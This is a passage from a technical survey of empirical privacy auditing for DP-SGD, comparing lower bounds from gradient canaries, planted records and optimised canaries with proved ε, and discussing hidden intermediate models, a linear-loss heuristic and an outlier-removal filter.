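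Cebere and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 62,006 parameters and a ResNet with 11 million on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 128, σ = 4 and 250 steps, with 5,000 training runs per audit. The formula gives μ = 3.95 at the end of training, or an ε of about 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The lower bounds matched the accountant's upper bound on both networks. Audits that instead used a mislabelled image, scored by its loss, gave lower bounds below that upper bound, in some settings far below it.

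The attack worked less well on a network of 68 parameters, trained on housing data in batches of 400. If 400 gradients of length C are spread evenly over 68 parameters with independent signs, they typically add about 2.4C to each parameter, which is comparable to the noise of 4C. The same calculation for 128 gradients in the ResNet gives about 0.003C. Choosing a parameter at random was therefore no longer enough on the housing data. Cebere and colleagues recovered nearly tight results by simulating the training in advance and choosing the parameter that moved least.

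The original audit used a decision threshold chosen on the same scores it reported, which inflates a lower bound. Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced the audit of the housing network with a randomly chosen parameter and recomputed its results with valid thresholds.

| Proved ε | Lower bound, original method | Lower bound, valid threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
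| 12 | 10.57 | 9.86 |
| 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The correction lowers the bound by a third at ε = 1 but by less than a tenth at the other values of ε. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from choosing the parameter at random. All these figures rely on Gaussian extrapolation because the direct formula cannot certify an ε above about 6.5 from 5,000 runs. The extrapolation is reasonable here because the score is Gaussian noise plus a nearly constant shift.

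From these results, Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models does not amplify privacy for a record that enters every step. This is true for the worst possible sequence of gradients, but not for all losses. When the loss is strongly convex, hiding the models does help protect such a record. The conclusion also assumes that some record could produce the same full-length gradient throughout training. In support, they cite research on privacy backdoors, where an attacker tampers with a network's architecture and starting parameters so that a chosen input produces gradients of nearly this kind. That research does not establish whether an ordinary record can do the same in an untampered network.

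The starting parameters may also matter more than the experiments suggest. Cebere and colleagues report that the attack on the convolutional network worked equally well when the adversary did not know the random starting values. This is puzzling because, with C = 1 and their learning rate of 0.01, the canary moves its parameter by only about 0.02 over 250 steps, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.005. The experiments used Xavier initialisation, a standard random scheme that, in its Gaussian form, gives the weights in a layer with 400 inputs and 120 outputs a standard deviation of about 0.06. An unknown starting value of that size should hide the canary's effect, unless the tested parameter started near zero, as bias terms often do. In audits by Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, varying the starting parameters nearly eliminated one lower bound.

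### When the canary misses some steps

In ordinary training, a record enters only a fraction of the batches. To imitate this, Cebere and colleagues inserted the crafted gradient at every fifth or every twenty-fifth step and lengthened the training to 1,250 or 6,250 steps, so that the gradient was still inserted 250 times. The accountant's ε stays the same, because an adversary who sees every update can ignore the steps without the crafted gradient. The noise from those steps is mixed into the final model, so an adversary who sees only that model cannot ignore them. The attack still did much better than the one using a mislabelled image, but it no longer reached the upper bound, and the gap grew as the insertions became rarer.

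If the other records ignore the canary, the same arithmetic as before gives the expected shortfall. The total push is still 250, but the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so μ falls from 3.95 to 1.77 with an insertion every fifth step and to 0.79 with one every twenty-fifth. ε falls from 24 to about 8.6 and 3.3, respectively.

A better attack might exploit the other records, because an early change to the model alters every later gradient, which could preserve the change despite the noise. Cebere and colleagues therefore also let the adversary design the loss landscape. In their simplified problem, the model has one parameter and the crafted gradient enters only at the first step. After that step, the parameter comes from N(0, σ²C²) without the canary or N(C, σ²C²) with it. Every later batch of B records raises the parameter by C if it is above C/2 and lowers it by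 C otherwise, while the noise in each later step has standard deviation σC/B, so a small early difference can grow into a large one.

Cebere and colleagues ran this process for 25 steps with σ from 1 to 8 and B from 1 to 16. At B = 16, the lower bound was as high after 25 steps as after the first, for every σ. When B was small relative to σ, the lower bound fell and then levelled off at a positive value. So further training does not always drive the leakage from one early use of a record to zero, as it does for convex losses with amplification by iteration. They point out that this also limits machine unlearning, the attempt to remove a record's influence from a trained model, because continued noisy training cannot guarantee complete removal when the loss is not convex.

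Large batches preserve the trace because their pushes are large relative to the noise. As B grows, the noise from later steps approaches zero, and in the limit the adversary can undo the known pushes to recover the exact value after the first step. At B = 16, the noise of the 24 later steps adds up to 0.31σC, compared with σC in the first step. At B = 1, it adds up to 4.9σC, which hides nearly everything except which side of C/2 the parameter ended up on, and can obscure even that.

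The audit's figures for this process need more caution than those for a canary at every step. Suppose that σ = 1 and the adversary can learn from the final model only whether the parameter was above C/2 after the first step. The adversary would guess correctly 69 percent of the time, and the true ε would be ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.8. But these error rates also fit a Gaussian curve with μ = 1, so the audit would report an ε of 4.38, as if the later noise had hidden nothing. Cebere and colleagues plotted an observed curve for σ = 4 and found it close to Gaussian. They also cite a central limit theorem, but Modi and colleagues show that it does not cover audits of the final model alone. The result for very large batches does not depend on extrapolating from a Gaussian curve. For small batches, hiding the intermediate models may protect more than the audit indicates.

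The evidence for any protection at small batch sizes comes from an attack that did not reach the worst-case bound. Cebere and colleagues checked that C/2 was the best threshold, but only for runs of two steps. A different loss landscape might preserve more of the trace over 25 steps.

Cebere and colleagues object that Annamalai implicitly assumes a batch that is large relative to the noise, and so misses the case where hiding the models may help. The objection is fair, since Annamalai's construction needs enormous batches. A theorem whose improvement depended on the ratio of batch size to noise would be compatible with both papers. But the small-batch regime looks narrow in practice. Sixteen records per batch were enough in Cebere and colleagues' landscape even at σ = 8, and their own CIFAR-10 networks used 128 records with σ = 4. At ordinary batch sizes, the other records could therefore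 preserve the trace if their gradients pushed in the right way. If anything protects an ordinary network, it must be that its gradients do not behave like this. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that a canary could steer the gradients so completely in a common architecture, but they leave the question open.

### Linear losses and random batches

The simplest assumption about the other records is that they do not respond to the trace at all. This is true for a linear loss, whose gradients never depend on the parameters. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, give an exact analysis of the final model in this case, with Poisson subsampling and without assuming that the adversary knows when the tested record took part. (Annamalai credits an earlier statement of the result to Choquette-Choo and colleagues.)

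With a linear loss, the final model equals the starting point minus the learning rate times the sum of all the clipped gradients and all the noise. Suppose that the adversary knows the starting point and which other records joined each batch. This extra knowledge can only help. The adversary subtracts the other records' gradients and divides by the learning rate. Up to sign, this leaves the noise from T steps, plus one copy of the tested record's gradient for every batch that the record joined. As with visible updates, only the component along that gradient matters. The record joins each batch with probability q, so the number of copies follows a binomial distribution. In units of C, the adversary has to distinguish

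N(0, σ²T) from Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T).

No analysis can improve this for linear losses. If all the other records have zero gradients and the tested record's gradient has length C, the final model has exactly these two distributions, even for an adversary without the extra knowledge.

When q = 1, the shift is always T, so μ is again √T/σ and hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy. A linear loss is therefore a worst case for privacy in full-batch training.

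When q is below 1, hiding the models does help. An adversary who sees the individual updates can give extra weight to steps with unusually large values, since the record was more likely to be in those batches. In the final model, those steps are mixed with all the steps that the record missed. For small q and many steps, both problems are approximately Gaussian, with

μ ≈ q√T · √(e^(1/σ²) − 1) if the updates are visible, and μ ≈ q√T/σ if they are hidden.

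The benefit of hiding the updates depends heavily on σ. In the example from Abadi and colleagues, with q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and σ = 4, hiding them lowers μ only from 0.254 to 0.250. With σ = 1, it lowers μ from 1.31 to 1.00, which reduces ε from about 6.0 to about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. For σ well below 1, the approximation for visible updates becomes inaccurate, and the comparison requires a numerical accountant. Hiding the models therefore adds little privacy when each step already has a lot of noise, even if the linear assumption holds.

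### The linear case as a heuristic

Steinke and colleagues suggest using the linear-loss ε as a rough estimate for ordinary networks. They observe that current attacks on the final model work best when the canary's gradient stays constant and is unrelated to the other gradients, and a linear loss has both properties. The estimate needs only T, q, σ and δ, so a trainer can calculate it before training, whereas their audits used about 60,000 GPU hours.

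They compared the heuristic with standard accounting and with audits of two kinds of model. One was a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 512 models trained on the canary and 512 without it. The other was Gemma 2, a Google language model, fine-tuned on a dataset of conversations called PersonaChat. They built its canaries from tokens that never occur in those conversations and looked for changes in the model's internal representations of these tokens, using 128 models with the canaries and 128 without. They kept the number of passes through the data fixed and adjusted the noise for each batch size to keep the heuristic ε roughly constant. Lower perplexity means better predictions of text.

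| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε | Accuracy or perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 | 79.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 79.9% |
| Wide ResNet | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 78.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 24.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

Smaller batches greatly increased the standard ε but hardly changed the audited ε or model quality. Steinke and colleagues argue that this challenges the usual advice to train privately with very large batches. If the heuristic is right, much of the apparent privacy advantage of large batches comes from assuming that the adversary can see the updates. This matters for large models because very large batches slow their training. But anyone who used smaller batches would still have to report the standard ε as the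 guarantee, since the heuristic is not a proven bound for neural networks.

The audits never exceeded the heuristic, but this is a weak test, because their values of 1.6 to 2.1 would also have fallen below an estimate half as large. The heuristic was an upper bound on the leakage found by the attacks that Steinke and colleagues tried. The true leakage could still be near 2, near 6 or above both.

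The lower bounds did follow the heuristic closely in one experiment, except in runs with very few steps. In this experiment, the canary had a constant gradient and all other gradients were zero. Steinke and colleagues ran it 100,000 times with the canary and 100,000 times without it, at sampling rates of 0.01 and 0.1. But constant gradients make this the linear case itself, so the agreement confirms the calculation and isn't evidence about neural networks.

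When Steinke and colleagues used a gradient canary alongside real training data, the lower bounds were much weaker than the heuristic and also weaker than those from planted images. Cebere and colleagues, by contrast, had found gradient canaries far stronger than a mislabelled image. Several differences between the experiments might explain this. Cebere and colleagues knew the batches and measured how far a parameter had moved from its starting value. Steinke and colleagues used random batches and took the inner product of the canary with the final parameters, without subtracting the starting values. If the starting values varied between runs, they would have added noise to the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* calls for more research on gradient canaries with final models, as a step towards tight audits with real records.

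### Where the heuristic gives too small an ε

Steinke and colleagues looked for cases where the true leakage exceeds their estimate, and found several. The mildest of these cases involve a regulariser, a term in the loss that depends only on the parameters. DP-SGD does not need to clip the regulariser's gradient, because the regulariser contains no private data.

One such regulariser erases the previous parameters at every step, so the final model reflects only the last step. The heuristic ε can fall as the number of steps grows, because noise accumulates along with the signal. In some settings, the ε of one step is therefore higher than the heuristic ε for the whole run. Taking the largest heuristic ε over all shorter runs handles this case.

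With a regulariser that halves the parameter at every step, ε can exceed even this corrected estimate. For three steps, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the linear loss gives ε = 2.222 and a single step gives 2.182, but halving gives at least 2.274. Halving weakens both the earlier pushes and the earlier noise, and the two effects almost cancel. In a wider search, the heuristic was higher than the halving example in most settings and was never more than about 3 percent too low. Because the halving example is strongly convex, the heuristic is not a strict upper bound even for the losses that are easiest to analyse.

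The heuristic can fail completely if the regulariser is unrestricted. Steinke and colleagues describe a regulariser that, at every step, shifts the contents of each parameter to the next, multiplies them by a large number v, and clears the first parameter. The tested record always contributes to the first parameter. If the model has at least T parameters, then after T steps it contains a separate noisy observation of every step. The multiplication makes the noise from later steps negligible by comparison. With v = 10, the noise variance of each observation is at most about 1.01σ², so the adversary learns nearly as much as someone who saw every update.

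The last counterexample uses maliciously chosen training records instead of a regulariser. If the tested record is in a step's batch, it adds 1 to a parameter reserved for that step. The other records cancel the noise in the parameters reserved for later steps. They also replace the value of the most recently used parameter with a large positive or negative number, depending on which side of a threshold it falls, so that later noise cannot obscure it. In 100,000 simulated runs, the lower bound from the final model matched the standard ε. As with Annamalai's loss, the batch must be large enough for the other records to make these changes despite clipping.

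Steinke and colleagues consider these examples too contrived to represent real training, and current attacks on networks fall far short of them. But the heuristic improves most on standard accounting when σ is small, which is also when the other records in a batch can more easily preserve a trace against the noise. Nearly all of the apparent improvement in that setting depends on the assumption that they do not preserve one.

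## An adversary who can plant records but not gradients

Several of the attacks that come closest to the proved ε insert gradients directly, which only someone inside the training process could do. An outsider can at most contribute a record, such as a photograph or an email, from which the trainer computes the gradient. Modi and colleagues focus on an adversary who plants a record and sees only the final model, because recent work treats this as the closest match to private training in practice. A trainer can enforce both restrictions by computing the gradients itself and keeping intermediate checkpoints private.

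### Why accounting starts from the gradient

The privacy proof for a training step uses only one fact about the tested record, which is that clipping limits its gradient to length C. Because the proof does not depend on the record itself, or on the network and loss that turned it into a gradient, the same ε holds for every architecture. For the same reason, the proof cannot exclude gradients that no record could produce.

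In logistic regression, an adversary who plants a record controls only part of its gradient. If the model assigns probability p to label 1, the gradient for a record with features x and label y is (p − y)x. The record fixes the line along which the gradient points, but the gradient's length also depends on the model's current error, |p − y|. With C = 1 and ‖x‖ = 10, the clipped gradient has length 1 until the error falls below 0.1. At an error of 0.05 its length is 0.5, which halves the step's μ.

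In a deep network, the direction also changes during training. An adversary who sees only the final model cannot observe these changes and has to choose a record without knowing which gradients it will produce. Cebere and colleagues considered finding a suitable record especially hard, so they let their adversary choose the gradients directly.

In *Beyond Membership*'s experiments, planted records revealed less than crafted gradients. They also revealed less at later steps, especially when the sampling rate was low, and the results varied with the clipping threshold, the learning rate and the number of steps. For a network trained from scratch on Purchase, crafted gradients gave estimates in line with the proved bound for replacing a record, while estimates from planted records never exceeded even the smaller bound for adding or removing one. These results come from particular attacks, so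 they don't show how much a better planted record would reveal.

### Weights, outputs and labels

Researchers often call an adversary who sees only the final model "black-box", but Modi and colleagues point out that the literature uses the term inconsistently. Someone who downloads the weights can compute anything that a person querying the model could learn, and much more. Someone who gets confidence scores can work out the predicted labels. By the post-processing property, leakage cannot increase from weights to scores or from scores to labels.

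Annamalai and De Cristofaro give their adversary the final weights, but their attack uses only the model's loss on the planted record. That loss can be computed from the probability the model assigns to the record's label, so their lower bounds also apply to an adversary who can query the model for probabilities. The attack ignores most of the information in the weights, so a better one may exist.

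An attacker can learn a great deal from a model's predicted labels alone. Modi and colleagues reproduced an attack on HAMP, a defence that makes a model less confident during training and replaces its confidence scores afterwards. The attack queries the model with 18 flipped and shifted copies of an image and records which copies the model labels correctly. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it detected 28.5 percent of the mislabelled images planted in the training data. HAMP adds no noise to the gradients, so it has no proved ε to compare with this result, but the result shows that hiding confidence scores is a poor substitute for limiting what the model memorises.

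### Choosing the initial parameters

The proved bound holds for any initial parameters, but earlier audits of the final model had mostly started from random ones. Annamalai and De Cristofaro instead started from parameters that already fitted similar data. They split each dataset in half, pre-trained a small convolutional network without privacy on one half, and trained it privately on the other. For CIFAR-10, they first pre-trained on CIFAR-100. The planted record was a blank image, and every batch contained the whole dataset.

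Pre-training shortens the other records' gradients, so the planted record is easier to detect. On MNIST, five epochs of pre-training cut the average clipped gradient in the first private step from 1.00 to 0.51, and the lower bound rose from 3.41 to 6.48. The table gives average lower bounds over five audits.

| Proved ε | MNIST, random start | MNIST, pre-trained | CIFAR-10, random start | CIFAR-10, pre-trained |
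|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 0.20 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 3.41 | 6.48 | 0.69 | 4.96 |

These figures are for the full private halves, with 30,000 MNIST images and 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. With only 1,000 records, the lower bounds at ε = 10 were 7.21 and 6.95.

The remaining gap to 10 is probably mostly statistical, because each audit used 100 models with the canary and 100 without it. The best possible attack on a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 10 makes each kind of error about 16 percent of the time. With 16 errors in each set of 100 models, the Clopper–Pearson correction and the Gaussian formula give a lower bound of about 6.3. The same calculation gives about 1.6 when the true ε is 4, and typically zero when it is 1. The measured values with pre-trained parameters are close to these, so the attack may be nearly optimal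 in this setting. The measured values may also be somewhat too high, because the thresholds were chosen on the same scores that were reported. Any lower bound above about 3.3 depends on the Gaussian formula, since the direct formula cannot give a higher value with 100 models of each kind.

Audits were also looser with a clipping threshold of C = 10 than with C = 0.1 or 1, because the noise grows with C but clipping never lengthens a planted record's gradient. Annamalai and De Cristofaro suggest that theorists might tighten the bound for large thresholds. A trainer would gain little from this. If no record could produce a gradient longer than some G below C, the trainer could lower the threshold to G without changing any gradient, and the ordinary proof would give the improved bound.

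The "worst-case" starting parameters came from ordinary pre-training rather than sabotage. In the final version of their paper, Annamalai and De Cristofaro argue that the assumption is reasonable when a trainer privately fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can find out the starting parameters and whoever published the model chose them. They also cite research in which attackers poisoned pre-trained models to make later membership attacks stronger. The experiments are less realistic in two other respects. The pre-training data for the final stage came from the same dataset as the private data, a closer match than most trainers would have, and the experiments used full batches, which are rare for large datasets.

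In a more practical test, Annamalai and De Cristofaro privately trained only the last layer of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, after pre-training the network on a public collection of small images. The models reached at least 91 percent accuracy. At ε = 10, the lower bound was 7.69 when the last layer started from random weights and 8.30 when it started from pre-trained ones. The planted record lay in the direction where ordinary data vary least. Training the last layer is a form of logistic regression, so the record's gradient kept pointing along directions that few other records affected. In this common use of private training, restricting the adversary to planting records seems to offer little protection.

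### Images optimised to be memorised

Choosing the initial parameters makes a simple canary more effective. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, improved the canaries themselves, looking for images that a model fits well after training on them and badly otherwise. They put a random half of 1,000 canaries into the training data, trained a small network without privacy, and calculated the loss on the included canaries minus the loss on the excluded ones. They then used a metagradient, which is a gradient taken through the whole training run, to find how changing each pixel would affect this difference. They adjusted the pixels to lower the difference, and repeated the process 500 times with new random splits.

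The resulting images look like random shapes and patterns. Producing a set takes about four to five days on one GPU, but an auditor can then reuse it for other networks and privacy levels. Boglioni and colleagues used the sets to audit networks trained with DP-SGD. Each audit used a single training run and had access only to the final model. They also tested a simpler method, suggested by a reviewer, that adjusts images to make their gradients as long as possible on an already trained network. The proved ε is 8 for every lower bound in the table.

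| Data | Private training starts from | Ordinary images | Metagradient canaries | Long-gradient canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random parameters | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Public pre-training | 0.69 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random parameters | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Public pre-training | 0.35 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| MNIST | Random parameters | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
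| MNIST | Public pre-training | 0.32 | 1.47 | 0.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random parameters | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Public pre-training | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.23 |

Pre-training raised the lower bound for metagradient canaries on all four datasets, although nobody designed the starting parameters to help an attacker. This supports the claim that the vulnerability Annamalai and De Cristofaro found is not specific to their unusual set-up.

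The highest lower bound in these experiments was 1.95, for a small vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. This is less than a quarter of the proved ε, but an audit from a single run is less precise than one that trains hundreds of models. Boglioni and colleagues tried many numbers of guesses and reported the largest result, which inflates it. At a proved ε of 1, the advantage of optimised canaries mostly disappeared. A simple method that a reviewer suggested beat the metagradient method on CIFAR-10, so better canaries can probably still be found.

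### Unusual but learnable text

For language models, a canary has to be unusual enough to stand out but close enough to normal text for the model to learn it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemma 3 models to write canaries in the style of internal emails from an energy company. The sampling temperature is raised to make unlikely words more common. At moderate temperatures the text is odd but readable, and at the highest it resembles random words.

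They fine-tuned Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The best temperature depended on how many parameters LoRA added. With very few, the model memorised fairly ordinary text most easily, and with more, it memorised stranger text most easily. Canaries made of completely random tokens worked well only when the whole model was trainable or the canaries appeared many times. The set of trainable parameters therefore limits which records can leave a strong trace, and the gradient-based proof does not include this limit.

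Most of their experiments used no privacy protection, but they also ran DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. In the longest run, of 2,700 steps, only the high-temperature canaries gave an estimated μ above 1.35. An attack at that level can detect 75 percent of the canaries at a 25 percent false positive rate. Earlier types of canary, including random tokens and real emails, would not have revealed this leakage.

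The matching upper bound, which assumes that the tested record enters every batch, is μ ≈ 13,000, corresponding to an ε in the tens of millions. Mitchell and colleagues also give a figure of about 572 for a record that enters five batches, which is closer to what happens but is not a guarantee. Comparing the estimate of 1.35 with either figure reveals very little about how tight the accounting is, because even perfect detection with 3,000 included and 3,000 excluded canaries would give an estimate of only 7.17. The experiment is more useful for comparing canaries and for showing that a low estimate from a weak canary can make nearly noiseless training look safe.

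Mitchell and colleagues also tested an adversary who sees only text that the fine-tuned model generated. This adversary trains a second model on 100,000 generated emails and looks for the canaries in that model. When the fine-tuned model was trained without DP-SGD, the attack detected many canaries, but it was much weaker than one using the fine-tuned model directly.

### Removing outlying records during training

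Stronger canaries are one way to narrow the gap between lower and upper bounds. Modi and colleagues deliberately tried to widen it, by changing DP-SGD so that planted records leave less of a trace while the proved ε stays the same. Their method periodically removes the records that look most unusual:

1. Run DP-SGD as usual, and give each record in a batch a score.
2. At the end of each epoch, find the k highest-scoring remaining records in each class.
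3. Replace the gradients of those records with zero for the rest of training.

The default score is the largest entry of the record's gradient. Other versions use the gradient's length, or how confidently the model rejects the record's label. The score may depend only on the record and the current private model. If it used the average gradient of the dataset, for example, one extra record could change every other record's score and so change many of the removals.

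The first of the proof's two parts shows that neighbouring datasets remain neighbouring after the filter removes the k highest-scoring records from each. Suppose the records in D have scores 9, 7, 4 and 2, and D′ also contains a canary with score 8. If k = 2, the filter removes 9 and 7 from D, leaving 4 and 2. It removes 9 and the canary from D′, leaving 7, 4 and 2. The filtered datasets still differ in one record, which is now the one with score 7.

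The second part extends ordinary composition to the filtered datasets. For any given sequence of models so far, the records that D and D′ share have the same scores in both. The filtered datasets are therefore neighbours, and the usual bound applies to the next step. The positions of the removed records may differ between the datasets, so the argument requires an algorithm that does not depend on the order of the records. Poisson-subsampled and shuffled DP-SGD both qualify. The filter uses no extra noise, so the trainer reports the same ε as before.

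In the example, the filtered datasets still differ, but the difference is now the record with score 7 instead of the canary. The filter would have removed that record if the canary had been absent. The defence therefore improves privacy in practice only if that record is harder to detect than the canary.

### Audits with and without the filter

For most audits, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with the canary and 200 without it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the filter removed five records per class each epoch, which over 100 epochs came to 8.3 percent of MNIST and 10 percent of CIFAR-10. On Purchase, it removed 6.5 percent of the data. The table gives their main lower bounds for small convolutional networks with a proved ε of 10.

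| Data | Canary | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST | Adversarial image | 3.03 | 0 |
| MNIST | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| MNIST | Direction of least variation | 3.46 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blank image | 0.46 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial image | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Direction of least variation | 2.93 | 0 |

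The headline numbers use the Gaussian curve and a threshold chosen on the reported scores. The next table uses half the models to choose the threshold and the other half to compute the bound. Each cell shows the lower bound without the filter, then with it. The planted record is a blank image or, on Purchase, a random record.

| Data and network | Gaussian formula | Direct formula |
|---|---|---|
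| MNIST, 400 models | 1.58 → 0 | 0.18 → 0 |
| MNIST, 1,000 models | 2.31 → 0 | 0.89 → 0 |
| Purchase | 2.05 → 1.28 | 0.40 → 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.61 → 0 | 0.08 → 0 |

The evidence is strongest on MNIST, where the improvement remains after both corrections. On CIFAR-10, the bounds for blank images were already so low without the filter that it could improve them little. Results also varied substantially by chance between experiments. Another MNIST experiment with a blank image gave 2.45 without the filter and 0.59 with it, instead of 3.71 and 0. On CIFAR-10, some alternative scores gave bounds of 1.1 to 1.4 with the filter, higher than several of the unfiltered results.

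Leakage is also possible when the lower bound is zero. With 200 models of each kind and a fixed threshold, even the best possible attack on a Gaussian mechanism would typically give a lower bound of zero if the true ε were below about 1.3.

The filter lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 combinations of dataset, network and privacy level. The exception was Purchase at ε = 10, where accuracy fell from 87.7 to 83.1 percent.

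The filter may remove a larger share of records from minorities. On a version of MNIST with coloured digits, where 0.5 percent of each class had an uncommon colour, it removed every minority record. When the minority made up a quarter of each class, the filter removed 3 to 4 percent of the minority and about 1 percent of the majority. Without the filter, minority records were easier to detect than majority records. A canary from the minority gave a lower bound of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for one from the majority.

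### Attacks that know about the filter

An adversary who knows about the filter would look for a record that avoids removal and still leaves a trace. Modi and colleagues tried to design such an image by repeatedly simulating filtered training. They lowered the initial model's loss on the image's false label and penalised scores above the removal threshold. The filter removed the original image after about 6 of 100 epochs, and the best designs lasted about 17. Without the filter, the designed image gave a lower bound of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original. With the filter, the bounds fell to 0 and 0.65.

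This is weak evidence against adaptive attacks, because the design objective partly hindered detection. If the initial model already assigns the false label to an image, training on the image changes little. The metagradient method instead searches for images whose loss is high unless the model has trained on them. Combining that objective with the penalty for removal would be a tougher test.

The filter did better against the label-only attack that had defeated HAMP. In a comparison without DP-SGD noise, the attack detected 0.95 percent of the planted images with the filter and 28.5 percent with HAMP, both at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The filter removes records before the model memorises them, so it does not depend on hiding the model's confidence.

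The filter failed against directly inserted gradients. In one attack, Modi and colleagues added 500 identical gradients just below the removal threshold, and the group's lower bound was 27.26 with or without the filter. In another, they added 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. The two groups cancelled out in ordinary training, giving a lower bound of 4.43. When the filter was set to remove only the larger gradients, nothing cancelled the smaller ones, and the lower bound rose to 27.26.

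These figures do not contradict the proved ε of 10, which applies to one record rather than hundreds. They are also a poor measure of the size of the leakage, because 27.26 is about the most the Gaussian formula can give after 200 trials of each kind without an error. The researchers could not reproduce the cancelling attack with actual records. They could control the directions of the gradients in a one-layer network, but not their sizes throughout training, and the filter consistently removed only about 1 percent of the records it was meant to remove.

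A single gradient might be enough to avoid the default filter if it is spread over many parameters. The filter scores a gradient by its largest entry, so a gradient of full length C spread evenly over a million parameters scores only C/1,000. Many ordinary gradients are less even and would score higher. Spreading the gradient out does not make it harder to distinguish from the trainer's noise, which is equally strong in every direction. The gradient attacks on the filter all used gradients concentrated in one parameter.

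### Lower leakage or a blind spot

Modi and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. The filtered algorithm may leak less than the theory predicts, or current audits with planted records may miss some of the leakage.

For the tested canaries, some of the reduction is probably real. If a canary takes part in 6 of 100 epochs, its own gradients contribute roughly √0.06 times the μ of the full run. At a proved ε of 10, μ falls from about 2 to 0.49, which corresponds to an ε of about 2, even for an adversary who sees every update. But this estimate leaves out the displaced records, which keep the two datasets different for the rest of training.

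An audit that measures only the loss on the canary could miss those records. To check for this, Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 MNIST models and tested whether the loss on any other training image revealed the canary's presence. The strongest such signal was much weaker than the canary's own signal without the filter, and it disappeared when they chose the test on one set of models and ran it on another. This makes it less likely that the audit misses a large leak through other records, but doesn't rule it out. Training noise can change which record the canary displaces, so a test of one fixed image may miss a trace spread over many.

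The narrow range of attacks is a bigger weakness. All the audited models in the DP-SGD experiments started from random parameters, although Annamalai and De Cristofaro had raised the lower bound on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 to 4.96 by using pre-trained ones. The experiments also did not include metagradient canaries. Until someone tries these, the results support a claim about common canaries, not about the best record an adversary could plant.

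For some losses, filtering cannot reduce the worst-case leakage. One example is again the linear loss −⟨w, x⟩, for which each record's gradient is −x. Suppose the tested record has length C, spread evenly over all coordinates but one, and the rest of the dataset consists of decoys of length C along the remaining coordinate. The filter removes decoys first, because their largest entry, C, is larger than any entry of the tested record. With enough decoys, it never reaches the tested record. The decoys are perpendicular to the tested record, so they do not obscure it. An adversary who sees every update can then learn as much as the standard bound allows, and with full batches, the adversary needs only the final model.

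### What a smaller upper bound would require

None of these papers proves a smaller upper bound for an adversary who can plant records but not gradients. They quote the standard upper bounds instead. No smaller bound can hold for every loss, because with a linear loss an adversary can produce any gradient by choosing the right record. A theorem would need assumptions about the network and the loss, and it would have to restrict the starting parameters to exclude privacy backdoors.

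If the adversary sees every update, the theorem would have to show that no permitted record can keep its gradient near length C for most of training. This looks difficult for ordinary classifiers, because a mislabelled image that contradicts many correct ones may have a high loss throughout. For last-layer training, the theorem could reduce a proved ε of 10 only slightly, because the lower bound is 8.30.

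If the adversary sees only the final model, a theorem could also use the changing direction of a record's gradients, since gradients that point in different directions change the final parameters less than gradients that all point the same way. But the proof would have to rule out records whose gradients stay aligned, and also show that the other records' gradients do not preserve or amplify a record's early effect on the parameters. Limiting the adversary to planted records does not guarantee the latter, because the construction in *It's Our Loss* uses only ordinary records and its final model still reveals as much as the full sequence of updates.

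## An adversary who knows less about the data or seeks something other than membership

The standard adversary knows every record except one and wants to find out whether that one was in the training data. A real attacker may know less, want something else, or both. Someone who downloads a hospital's model probably has few of the other patients' records. That person may already know that a neighbour was a patient there and want to learn the diagnosis. Several groups have calculated how much less an adversary can achieve with incomplete knowledge, against an ordinary dataset, or with a different goal. Their bounds can be far smaller than the standard ε, but each covers fewer situations.

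### An adversary who lacks the tested record

In *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2022) weakened the standard adversary as little as they could. The best attack on Gaussian noise has to distinguish N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1), and it relies on knowing in which direction the record would move the output. Their adversary knows how far the record would move the output, but not the direction. If the output is a single number, the adversary doesn't know the sign of the shift, so the mean with the record could be μ or −μ.

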